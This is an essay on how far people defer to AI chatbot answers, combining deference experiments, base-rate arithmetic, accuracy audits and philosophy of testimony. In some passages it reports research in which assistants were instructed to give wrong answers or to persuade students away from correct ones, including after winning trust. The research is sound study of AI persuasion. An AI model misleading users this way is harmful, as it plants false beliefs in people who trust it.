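Other experiments have tested money and feedback separately. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the last of the five experiments, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the payments and penalties raised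 the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Money therefore made people somewhat more willing to go against the AI, but people without AI still did better, getting 27% right whether or not money was at stake.

Feedback seems to matter more. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the assistant gave students four answers and then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they felt sure about. It succeeded 21% of the time when the students had learned that the four answers were wrong, and 48% of the time when they had received no feedback.

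The improvement in Study 3 shows that people can do better under favourable conditions, but they are probably less careful when using a chatbot at home, where they are rarely told whether each answer was right.

### What the 80% figure means

Shaw and Nave's 80% figure isn't a good estimate of how often people believe wrong AI answers in general, partly because their assistant gave wrong answers that people often reach on their own. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then reads "10 cents" in the chat counts as following a wrong answer, even though the assistant didn't change their mind.

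In Study 1, for every 100 puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, participants opened the chat on about 53 and followed the wrong answer on about 42. But they got only about 14 more puzzles wrong than people working alone did, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by having students answer first and then making the assistant argue for the opposite answer, so any student who ended up agreeing with it must have changed their mind. In an experiment without feedback, the assistant argued against answers that students were unsure of and changed their minds about 89% of the time. It was no more successful when arguing for a true answer than for a false one.

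Students were harder to persuade when they held a firm belief. In the later experiment, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about, and it succeeded in fewer than half of the conversations without feedback. Other students saw only a one-line message giving the wrong answer, with no argument. Across all conditions, the message persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. This suggests that much of the persuasive effect comes from the explanation given with a wrong answer. Most chatbots aren't told to win an argument, so these rates may also be higher than in ordinary use.

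Shaw and Nave's participants decided when to consult the assistant, so the 80% figure covers only answers that people asked for. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never. People who choose to consult an assistant are presumably more inclined to believe its answers, so the figure may not apply to an AI Overview that appears without a request.

The film experiments suggest that AI answers also influence people who didn't request them. In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, participants could decline to answer any question. With no money at stake, people without AI declined 35% of the questions, while people with AI declined only 1%. Correct answers fell from 27% without AI to 7% with it, so the AI must have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. The questions also had no intuitive wrong answer that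 people were likely to give on their own.

### Whether people were wrong to defer

Following the assistant may have been sensible. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know about the hidden instructions, and anyone used to ChatGPT had reason to expect it to solve a short puzzle. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also began with high trust in the assistant and lost it only when feedback showed them that it was wrong. They had been told that the assistant might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this general warning evidently had little effect.

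Deferring to the assistant didn't lower people's scores on average, because it was right about half the time and people working without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. In four of the five conditions in the table, participants with access to the assistant solved more puzzles than those without it. The exception was the group given rewards and feedback, who did well enough on their own that an assistant with this accuracy was of little help.

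Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They write that it is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that performs better than the user may be the best choice. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's proposal to judge a person's strategy instead of each outcome.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people in their film experiments can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that in advance. When no money was at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. Confidence of 76 would have been sensible if the AI had been right about three-quarters of the time, as many people might have assumed. The experiments do show that a reasonable expectation can badly mislead people when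 a system is weak on a particular kind of question. Several more advanced models got most of the film questions right, so people who relied on those models in the same way would have done better.

The word "surrender" also implies that people accepted answers without scrutinizing them, which Shaw and Nave didn't observe directly. Across the three studies, participants followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they consulted, and the researchers counted all of these cases as surrender. Participants rejected another 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong. Some of those who followed a wrong answer may have thought about it carefully, found the explanation convincing, and missed the error.

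The studies also can't settle whether Maynard is right about why people defer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether humanlike cues cause people to defer. People may have followed the assistant because it was fluent and friendly, or because they expected a computer to be good at puzzles.

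### Four weeks of help with the news

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but people use chatbots for months or years. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate. But when they judged new items without help in the fourth week, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began.

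About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fake news, even as their performance declined. The researchers classed one-fifth of them as "Dependency Developers", who at first judged for themselves but gradually came to accept the AI's guidance passively. One participant said the chatbots had stressed the need to check several sources but had taught them little about exploring the context of the images.

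The study suggests how people might come to accept wrong answers more often over time, although it didn't measure how often they did. A user who gets worse at judging news alone has less to check a chatbot's answer against, and so is less likely to notice a conflict. The size of the decline in judgment is uncertain because the study included only 67 people and about 50 news items. Boredom or differences in difficulty between the earlier and later items could have contributed to the decline.

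### When people reject the AI

People don't defer to AI on everything. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Beside each account, a slider showed the verdict and confidence of what participants believed was an AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

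Participants were reluctant to accept the AI's judgment that an account was a lie. On a 100-point scale, they rated accounts the AI classed as lies 19 points more truthful than the AI did, and accounts it classed as true only 5 points less truthful. The more confidently the AI classed an account as a lie, the further participants' ratings were from its own.

That last result may be partly arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and puts every rating near the middle of the scale will end up further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But this doesn't explain why people with the accurate detector did worse than the detector itself. Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the chance of rating a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, which would be 0.5 for someone guessing. The accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself and the people it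 advised scored 0.76, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

Overconfidence seems to be one reason people departed from the AI's verdicts. Participants with the accurate lie detector rated their own performance as slightly better than the AI's on average, although people typically judge correctly whether someone is lying only 54% of the time. Those who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its verdicts, but the link was modest. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people were also wary of calling someone a liar, since a false accusation has social consequences. The participants had no money at stake, and the instructions didn't mention consequences for the writers, so people might behave differently in an insurance office or a court.

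Participants in this study saw the AI's verdict without asking for it. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some people could choose whether to see a lie detector's predictions. Those who chose to see them were more likely to go along with an accusation than people who saw them automatically. This is another reason to suspect that Shaw and Nave's 80% would be lower if people hadn't requested the answers.

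People's tendency to accept claims by default may also have worked against the AI in Loconte and colleagues' study, because participants who believed the writer had to reject the AI's accusation. Someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opened has no competing account to believe and is unlikely to think they are good at guessing opening dates.

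## Why the truth of accepted answers follows the system's accuracy

Shaw and Nave's assistant was right about half the time, and most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies. Most chatbots are right far more often, so we can't use the acceptance rates from these experiments directly to estimate how often the answers people accept from a chatbot are true.

The share of accepted statements that are correct depends on three numbers. The base rate of accuracy, b, is the share of a source's statements that are correct. The rate h is the share of correct statements that a person accepts, and f is the share of wrong statements they accept. Both h and f are 1 for someone who accepts everything. If a person can't tell correct statements from wrong ones at all, h and f are equal, however trusting or suspicious the person is.

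### The Park-Levine model

According to Levine, Hee Sun Park had the idea as a master's student that people should judge truths more accurately than lies. In 2001, Park and Levine published a formula for how this difference affects the results of deception experiments.

A listener can judge a statement correctly by accepting a truth or by rejecting a lie. Accepted truths make up b × h of all statements. Lies make up 1 − b of all statements, and the listener rejects 1 − f of them. Adding the two gives the share of all judgments that are correct:

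accuracy = b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

Michaelian works through an example with averages that Levine and colleagues published in 1999, an h of 0.779 and an f of 0.651. Suppose someone hears 2,000 statements, half of them lies. The listener accepts 779 of the 1,000 truths and rejects 349 of the 1,000 lies, which makes 1,128 correct judgments, or 56%. (Bond and DePaulo's average of 54% comes from a larger set of studies, in which h was 0.61 and f was 0.53.)

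If 1,800 of the 2,000 statements are honest, the same listener accepts about 1,402 truths and rejects about 70 lies, so accuracy rises to 74%. If only 200 are honest, accuracy falls to 39%. The listener is equally good at telling truths from lies in all three cases, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know how many of the statements were lies.

With these values of h and f, accuracy rises by 4.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in honesty. How much it rises depends on truth bias. Someone with no truth bias, who accepted 60% of truths and 40% of lies, would be right 60% of the time no matter how many of the statements were lies.

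### Tests of the model

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any values of h and f. An experiment can test whether h and f stay the same as the share of lies changes. If they do, a graph of accuracy against the share of honest statements will be a straight line. If listeners become more suspicious when they hear more lies, the line may bend.

In 2006, Levine and three colleagues tested the model with eight proportions of truths and lies. As the model predicted, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths.

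Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, found that accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths even when judges could talk to the person they were judging. The pattern appeared in all three of their experiments, which had 120, 205 and 243 participants. It held whether judges took part in the conversation or only watched it, whether or not they already knew the speaker, and whether they had previously been exposed to truths or to lies. The average correlation between the share of truths and accuracy was 0.61, which is strong but leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so the model predicts averages better than individual results.

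The communication researcher Judee Burgoon, who favours interpersonal deception theory, disputed these conclusions. The theory holds that listeners are sensitive to whether a speaker is honest and that taking part in the conversation matters. In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015), Burgoon objected that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. Burgoon also argued that the 2014 experiments were based on a misunderstanding of interactive deception, and that people's judgments do change as a speaker's messages become more or less deceptive.

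Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, replied using Burgoon's own data from interactive experiments. They concluded that people are insensitive to whether others are honest, with or without interaction.

Burgoon is right that the formula doesn't explain why people accept what they do, but it still gives the share of what they accept that is true, because it works for any h and f, whatever produces them. The objection about sensitivity matters more. If people could reliably tell when a speaker was honest, h would be much higher than f, but in Bond and DePaulo's results the two differ by only eight percentage points.

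### From correct judgments to true beliefs

Judgment accuracy counts every lie the listener rejects as a success. But a listener who rejects a statement usually gains no new belief. To find out how much of what the listener believes is true, we have to look only at the accepted statements.

Michaelian does this with a measure called "honesty accuracy", the share of the statements a listener judges honest that really are honest. The same calculation works for correct and wrong answers from a chatbot:

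true share of accepted answers = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

When half of the 2,000 statements are lies, the listener accepts 779 truths and 651 lies, so 54% of the accepted statements are true. When nine in ten are honest, the listener accepts about 1,402 truths and 130 lies, and the true share rises to 91.5%, compared with 90% for someone who believed everything.

Whether it is worth listening for lies can depend on whether we measure the share of judgments that are correct or the share of accepted statements that are true. Michaelian quotes O'Sullivan's observation that if people are honest 90% of the time, someone who always believes them is wrong only 10% of the time. The listener in the example is wrong 26% of the time, mostly because they reject true statements. At this listener's acceptance rates, believing everything produces more correct judgments whenever more than about 61%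 of statements are honest. But the statements the listener accepts are slightly more likely to be true than if they believed everything, because wrongly rejecting a truth doesn't create a false belief.

### Acceptance as a multiplier

The calculation is easier to follow with odds. A system that gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a correct answer. The user keeps a fraction h of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so the odds among the accepted answers are:

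odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × (h ÷ f)

In the earlier example of a thousand answers, the user accepted 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Dividing 0.95 by 0.80 gives a multiplier of about 1.19, which raises the odds that an answer is correct from 9:1 for all answers to about 10.7:1 for accepted ones. This matches the 855 correct and 80 wrong answers the user accepted, 91.4% of which were correct.

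Being more suspicious of every answer doesn't make the accepted ones more likely to be true. Someone who becomes half as likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, keeps the same multiplier, so they accept half as many answers and the same proportion of those are false. The multiplier improves only if the user gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The table applies the formula to four sets of acceptance rates. The last three columns give the share of accepted answers that would be true if the source were right 50%, 90% or 99% of the time.

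| Acceptance rates from | h | f | h ÷ f | Source 50% right | Source 90% right | Source 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Lie-detection averages | 77.9% | 65.1% | 1.20 | 54.5% | 91.5% | 99.2% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 | 53.7% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| Shaw and Nave, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 | 61.5% | 93.5% | 99.4% |

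The source's accuracy makes far more difference than the user's judgment. When the source goes from 50% to 90% right, the share of accepted answers that are true rises by at least 32 percentage points in every row. If the source is 90% right, even people with rewards and feedback end up only 3.5 points above someone who accepts everything. Bond and DePaulo's averages give a multiplier of 1.15 and a true share of 91.2%, almost the same as the older lie-detection figures.

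Users who judge answers also miss some true beliefs. Given 1,000 answers from a source that is 90% right, a person with the Study 1 rates would avoid 20 false beliefs but miss 66 true ones. A person with the lie-detection rates would avoid 35 and miss 199. The group with rewards and feedback did best, avoiding 42 false beliefs and missing 70 true ones.

A modest improvement in an AI system can raise the odds that an accepted answer is correct by more than users' own judgment does. In Oumi's tests, the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% in four months, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. The judgment of people who received rewards and feedback multiplied the odds by 1.6. A reader who accepted every overview would have gained the full benefit of the improvement without becoming any more careful.

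Still, better judgment can be worthwhile when mistakes do serious harm. If the source is 90% right, 6.5% of the answers accepted by the people with rewards and feedback are wrong, about a third less than the 10% for someone who accepts everything. Errors also fall by about a third when the source is 99% right, but the drop looks small in the table because there are so few errors to remove.

### When judgment would matter more

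The system's accuracy is the main influence on the share of accepted answers that are true only when users accept correct and wrong answers at similar rates. If the system is right 90% of the time, a user would have to accept correct answers at 11 times the rate of wrong ones for 99% of the accepted answers to be true. Someone who accepted 95% of the correct answers could then accept only about 9% of the wrong ones. Even with rewards and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 58% of the wrong answers.

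The experts who questioned students about cheating came much closer. If they had been right exactly 90% of the time about both honest and dishonest students, their multiplier would have been 9. Applied to a source that was right 90% of the time, that multiplier would have made 98.8% of what they accepted true. But they could ask questions and gather evidence, while someone reading a chatbot's answer often has only the answer to judge by.

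The multiplier can also be lower than those in the table. Jones and colleagues found that true answers persuaded students more than false ones only when the students were already very confident in their own view. When the assistant gave a one-line answer with no argument, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. Someone asking about a subject they know little about may therefore have a multiplier close to 1, which would make the share of their accepted answers that are true close to the system's accuracy.

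### Using laboratory rates outside the laboratory

The figures for sources that are 90% or 99% right are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that people would accept the same shares of correct and wrong answers as they did in the laboratory, where the assistant was wrong about half the time. The deception experiments support this assumption for lies told by people, but it may not hold for everyday use of an AI system.

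People may stop looking for errors in a system that rarely makes them, and then f would rise towards h and the multiplier would approach 1. But an occasional strange answer might stand out more among hundreds of good ones, which would lower f.

If people learn that a system is unreliable, they may accept fewer of its answers, right and wrong alike. This could greatly reduce the number of false beliefs they acquire without changing the share of accepted answers that are true. Learning which kinds of questions the system gets wrong would be more useful, because people could then reject its answers to those questions and accept the rest.

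The multiplier of 1.16 may also be too high for facts that a user can't work out, because Shaw and Nave's participants could solve some of the puzzles themselves.

### How accurate AI systems are now

The value of b depends on the system and on what people ask. Two recent studies give very different figures because they measured different things.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The models couldn't search the web or run code. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, while the weakest, a small, fast model, answered 69% correctly.

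The study also reports a much stricter measure. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries. The five best models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. One mistake in 16 tries is enough to fail a group, so the share of wrong answers can be much lower than the 14% of groups that failed. People usually ask a question once, so the single-try figure is the right one for b.

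If a system is right 97% of the time, 97% of the answers accepted by someone who accepts everything will be true. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in Study 1, that share would be 97.4%. At the rates seen with rewards and feedback, it would be 98.1%.

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* aren't typical of what people ask. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, which probably makes them harder for AI than most simple questions. Most of them test skills such as counting, reading an image or following instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how often a chatbot gets a historical date or medical advice right.

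The second study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, conducted with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then assessed 2,709 responses.

The study's best-known figure, 45%, is the share of responses in which the journalists found at least one "significant" issue of any kind. An issue could concern accuracy, sources, missing context, confusing opinion with fact, or adding a slant to a broadcaster's reporting. The figure is not the share of answers that were wrong, because an entirely true response could count towards it for having no sources.

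Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of responses. Significant accuracy issues, including misquotations, affected 20%. The remaining 80% is therefore a better rough estimate of b than 55%, although some of those responses had minor errors and many of the inaccurate ones will have contained plenty of true statements. If b were 80%, about 82% of accepted answers would be true at the Study 1 rates.

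There are other reasons to be careful with the 45% figure. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own news sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do. And the journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, which might have made them stricter.

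The 45% figure is also old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the first and second rounds of research, and companies have replaced their models several times since then. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the responses.

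### When a high average misleads

A system's average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It is right on 97.5% of the 800 easy questions but only 60% of the 200 hard ones, so the hard questions account for 80 of its 100 errors. With the Study 1 rates, about 98% of the accepted answers to easy questions would be true, but only 64% of the accepted answers to hard ones. Someone who relied on the 90% average would trust the assistant's answers to hard questions too much.

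The EBU study found differences of this kind. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% for how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines, detailed figures, and questions that mixed fact with opinion.

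The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker similarly argues that human testimony is "not a unitary category", so it isn't enlightening to ask how reliable it is as a whole. Michaelian replies that there is still a fact about how often people's statements are true, and that the formula needs nothing more. That rate is enough to work out what share of a person's beliefs are true overall. But someone deciding whether to believe one answer should use the system's accuracy on that kind of question, if they know it.

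Users may find it hard to guess which kinds of question those are, because they might judge by what they find easy themselves. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models do badly on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among those where the models were least accurate. The models did no better on questions that all four human testers had solved than on those that only three had solved.

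Many of the models' errors would also be hard to spot. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If a model says there are 23 objects when there are 24, users would have to count the objects themselves to notice.

The true share also gives every belief equal weight. Suppose a person asks 990 trivial questions and 10 about drug doses. If the assistant gets 5 doses wrong, its overall accuracy can still be above 90%, even though those 5 answers could do more harm than all its other errors together. People may also want information about an earthquake most urgently in the first few days, when the facts are changing and an assistant is more likely to be out of date.

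A source can even have an excellent record because it lies only when a lie will do the most damage. A fraudulent financial adviser might tell the truth about interest rates, tax rules and market history for years, and lie only about where the client's money is. Almost everything the client has accepted is true, but the one false belief may cost them their savings.

Jones and colleagues created a small version of this situation. In their first experiment, the assistant gave some students correct answers to four questions in a row, and feedback confirmed each one. It then argued to 24 of these students for a false answer to a question they were unsure about, and it persuaded them more often than chance would predict.

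## Whether trust without monitoring can be justified

Someone who believes everything an accurate source tells them will end up with mostly true beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are justified or count as knowledge. Evidence about how people listen can't settle this alone, because people may do things that knowledge doesn't require. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, gives the example of pulling a face while opening a tight jar, which many people do even though it isn't what opens the jar.

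### A right to believe or a duty to monitor

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tyler Burge defended a right to believe by default. Under his "Acceptance Principle", which Herbert sets out, a person may accept anything that is intelligible and presented as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks people may rely on the word of others as they rely on their eyes and memory, without first proving that any of these work. He argues that a source able to express something intelligibly and present it as true is presumably rational. On Herbert's reading, a person loses the right only when a reason for doubt is already available to them, and they have no duty to look for one.

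Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls such a right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". One of the main arguments for it runs as follows:

1. People often gain knowledge from what others tell them.
2. A hearer generally can't confirm independently that a particular speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge this way only if they have a right to trust speakers without confirmation.
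4. So they have that right.

Fricker agrees that people gain knowledge from others but argues that they can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. Nobody could show from scratch that people in general tell the truth, because everyone learned language and much else as a child by simply believing adults. But a hearer only has to judge one speaker on one occasion. A person who is wrong about many things is still a good source on what they had for breakfast, and a usually reliable person may be a poor source on a subject that upsets them.

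Fricker holds that a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent, and that a hearer must monitor the speaker for both throughout the conversation. This monitoring is mostly unconscious and doesn't require detailed vetting, but it must be good enough that the hearer would notice any signs of untrustworthiness. If none appear, the hearer may take the speaker to be sincere. The hearer may also assume competence on everyday matters such as the speaker's name or workplace, but needs some specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities for subjects that people often get wrong.

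Burge and Fricker both let hearers believe a stranger who seems normal, but they differ over a hearer who isn't paying attention. If the speaker tells the truth and the hearer has no reason for doubt, Burge finds nothing wrong. Fricker would say that the hearer was gullible, even though the belief turned out to be true.

Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, invented a character called Polyanna to show the difference. Polyanna thinks the best of everyone, and it never occurs to her that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. In Herbert's version, Erika tells Polyanna something she has no reason to doubt. If Erika knows it is true, then on Burge's principle Polyanna comes to know it too. But Polyanna would have believed Erika even if she'd had excellent reasons not to. Goldberg concludes that her way of forming beliefs can't be justified, and Fricker can explain this by her failure to monitor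 speakers.

The example is also a problem for Fricker. Suppose another listener watches Erika carefully but is so bad at detecting lies that she would miss nearly all of them. Herbert points out that this listener would hardly be better off than Polyanna. Monitoring therefore has to work reasonably well to make the difference between justified belief and gullibility.

### Reliable but insensitive beliefs

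Michaelian argues that monitoring for dishonesty doesn't work well enough. Fricker's argument requires that most lies come with real signs, that hearers look for the right ones, and that they act on what they notice. The lie-detection research casts doubt on all three. Michaelian contrasts listening with remembering, where people do seem to monitor effectively. They check whether an apparent memory is vivid and fits their other beliefs, which helps them tell real memories from imagined ones.

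In the previous section's calculations, people who monitor for lies end up with almost the same share of true beliefs as those who trust blindly. Michaelian's blind truster is less extreme than Polyanna and will disbelieve a speaker they already know to be untrustworthy, but doesn't look for signs of dishonesty.

If honesty is common enough, both methods are reliable, meaning that they produce mostly true beliefs. But neither usually produces sensitive beliefs, which are beliefs the person wouldn't have held if they had been false. Suppose Anna really was at the dentist when she missed the meeting, and her co-worker believes her. The belief is true and comes from a reliable method, but it is insensitive, because the co-worker would also have believed her if she had been at the football match and told the same story.

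Michaelian assumes that justification requires reliability and that knowledge requires sensitivity. On those assumptions, most of what people learn from others may be justified without being knowledge, at least at first, but it can become knowledge later. If Anna had gone to the match, by Tuesday someone would probably have mentioned seeing her there, and the co-worker would have stopped believing that she was at the dentist. The co-worker's belief has therefore become sensitive by Tuesday, even though nothing in the co-worker's mind has changed.

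Hearers most often find out later whether a statement was true when it was important and came from someone they will meet again. Nobody may follow up a stranger's trivial remark, so belief in it may never become sensitive to whether it is true. Even when the truth does come out, it may be too late to correct the belief. Michaelian notes that people often forget where they learned something, so discovering that a source was dishonest doesn't always remove the beliefs that came from it.

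### Whether monitoring is redundant

Herbert sets aside the question of how good people are at monitoring and argues that they don't need to monitor if reliabilism is right. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who picks a marble blindfolded from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones will probably get a red one. Inspecting each marble first would also produce mostly red ones, but it isn't necessary. In the same way, someone who hears mostly true statements needs only to understand and remember them to end up with mostly true beliefs.

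The marbles stand for an honest community, and Herbert attributes its honesty to social norms. People who discover a lie resent the liar, and others who hear of it disapprove. The liar may lose standing, lose help from others, or even be shunned. Most people have also accepted the norm as their own, so they feel guilty about lying even when nobody is likely to find out. People still lie, but Herbert thinks they do so rarely enough for blind trust to be reliable.

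Herbert grants, for the sake of argument, that monitoring might still be more reliable than blind trust, but denies that monitoring is therefore necessary for knowledge. For example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya says pasta. Checking Katya's food diary would reduce the risk of error. But if Katya knows she had pasta and says so, Fatima surely knows it too, without seeing the diary. If knowledge required the most reliable method available, people could no longer have gained it through mental arithmetic once everyone had a calculator on their phone.

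Herbert accepts that if Polyanna lives among honest people, her beliefs are reliably formed, so a reliabilist has no grounds for denying that she knows what they tell her. Anyone who still thinks she is doing something wrong has to name a fault other than unreliability, such as irrationality or caring too little about the truth.

The redundancy argument is stronger against Goldberg than against Fricker. Goldberg requires monitoring as part of a reliable process, so he has to answer the argument. Fricker's 1994 case for monitoring also rests on her view that people must be able to defend what they claim to know. Polyanna couldn't honestly offer even a modest defence such as "She seemed perfectly normal", because she never considered whether the speaker seemed normal.

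Herbert also measures reliability by the proportion of beliefs that are true. A belief can be likely to be true by this measure and still could easily have been false, just as someone who draws a red marble blindfolded from a jar of mostly red marbles could easily have drawn a blue one. Some philosophers think a true belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.

### Fricker's reply to the lie-detection evidence

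Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* examines the principle that a person knows something only if they couldn't easily have formed a similar but false belief by the same method. This is very demanding in conversation. If a friend might easily lie to you, you can't gain knowledge even from the friend's true statements unless you would have caught the lies. Under this principle, a listener gains knowledge only if they would catch every falsehood they might easily encounter.

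Fricker argues that such a filter can only be good or bad for a particular environment, so people may have one even though they classify only about 54% of statements correctly in experiments. A birdwatcher may recognise every robin in her own garden but, with the same eyesight, be unable to tell robins from a similar species, the imaginary "bobbin", that lives where she goes on holiday. In another example, a teenager called Ella can tell when her friends are lying because they seldom lie and feel guilty when they do. The same skill fails her when she moves to a school full of practised liars.

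For Fricker, testing people on videos of strangers is therefore a little like testing their eyesight in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors. The experiments also measure only how well people detect lies from a speaker's manner, but ordinary listeners often know the speaker's record, what sort of person usually tells the truth about the subject, and whether this speaker has a motive to lie. They can also doubt a statement somewhat without rejecting it. In the experiment where judges knew each speaker's incentives, they could tell lies from truths almost perfectly, which supports her.

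Listeners can judge competence by similar means. Someone with car trouble trusts the man at the garage with oily overalls and a spanner. The overalls are a sensible guide to skill, though not proof of it, in a society where garages mostly employ real mechanics.

Fricker claims only that the experiments haven't shown most people to be bad at filtering. She doesn't claim to have shown that they are good at it. If they turned out to be bad at it, she would conclude that they should improve. They could at least learn to recognise when they can't tell who is lying, and suspend judgement in those cases.

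Grodniewicz, in *Effective filtering*, objects that no experiment could satisfy Fricker. Each student at Ella's school hears a different set of speakers, so a researcher would have to recreate a slightly different environment for each student. Research on couples, friends, and parents with their children comes closest to what Fricker wants. Many of these studies find that people detect lies less accurately in close relationships than between strangers. Others find slightly higher accuracy, but never above 65%.

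Grodniewicz also doubts that people could filter statements as they hear them, even with practice. On his account, the mind quickly checks whether a statement fits with what the person already knows, so people reject "Soft soap is edible" at once but believe a plausible falsehood. They consider who said it through a slower process, which by then can only prompt them to reconsider. If Grodniewicz is right, people often take a source's unreliability into account after they have already believed the statement.

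### How occasional detection keeps speakers honest

Grodniewicz nevertheless thinks monitoring matters because of its effect on speakers. Some listeners sometimes catch a falsehood, usually after a delay, and the speaker's reputation suffers. This risk makes people lie less, which benefits even small children, who can hardly monitor anyone. Grodniewicz builds on Dan Sperber's reply to Michaelian that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant.

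Grodniewicz cites a 2019 analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, which combined data from 429 experiments involving more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants rolled a die or did something similar, then reported the result, and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. They gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. The wish to appear honest fits Grodniewicz's account, but the experiments don't show that other people's vigilance produced it. He acknowledges that his evidence here is weaker than the evidence that people are bad at spotting individual lies.

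He extends the argument to honest mistakes. An incompetent speaker saves the effort of finding things out and may sound convincing for a while, but someone eventually notices the errors. This may not always happen. Grodniewicz discusses Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, which suggests that the most prominent ones are often unreliable and that people rarely check their predictions later.

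Grodniewicz concludes that people are entitled by default to believe what others tell them, because they belong to a community that monitors speakers. This partly answers Herbert. Any one listener can do without monitoring as long as others continue it, because their monitoring keeps speakers honest. Polyanna benefits from her neighbours' suspicion. If everyone in town were like her, liars would have little reason besides conscience to hold back.

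### Which premises hold for a chatbot

The redundancy argument needs only a high share of true statements, whatever the cause. Among people, this share is hard to measure directly, so Herbert infers from social norms that it is high. Surveys suggest that people tell one or two lies a day, but as Grodniewicz says, nobody knows how many true statements they make. Researchers can measure the share for a chatbot by checking its answers against known facts, as Oumi did with AI Overviews. In this respect, the reliabilist case for blind trust rests on better evidence for AI than for people.

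That evidence covers particular kinds of question, but a method's reliability depends on how broadly one describes it. Fricker imagines a mechanic who is always right about her car and wildly wrong about driving directions. Believing the mechanic about cars is a reliable method, but believing the mechanic in general may not be. Chatbots raise the same problem because their accuracy varies so much between questions. Someone who believes a chatbot about everything is using a single method for all questions, and philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing which description to use when judging a method's reliability.

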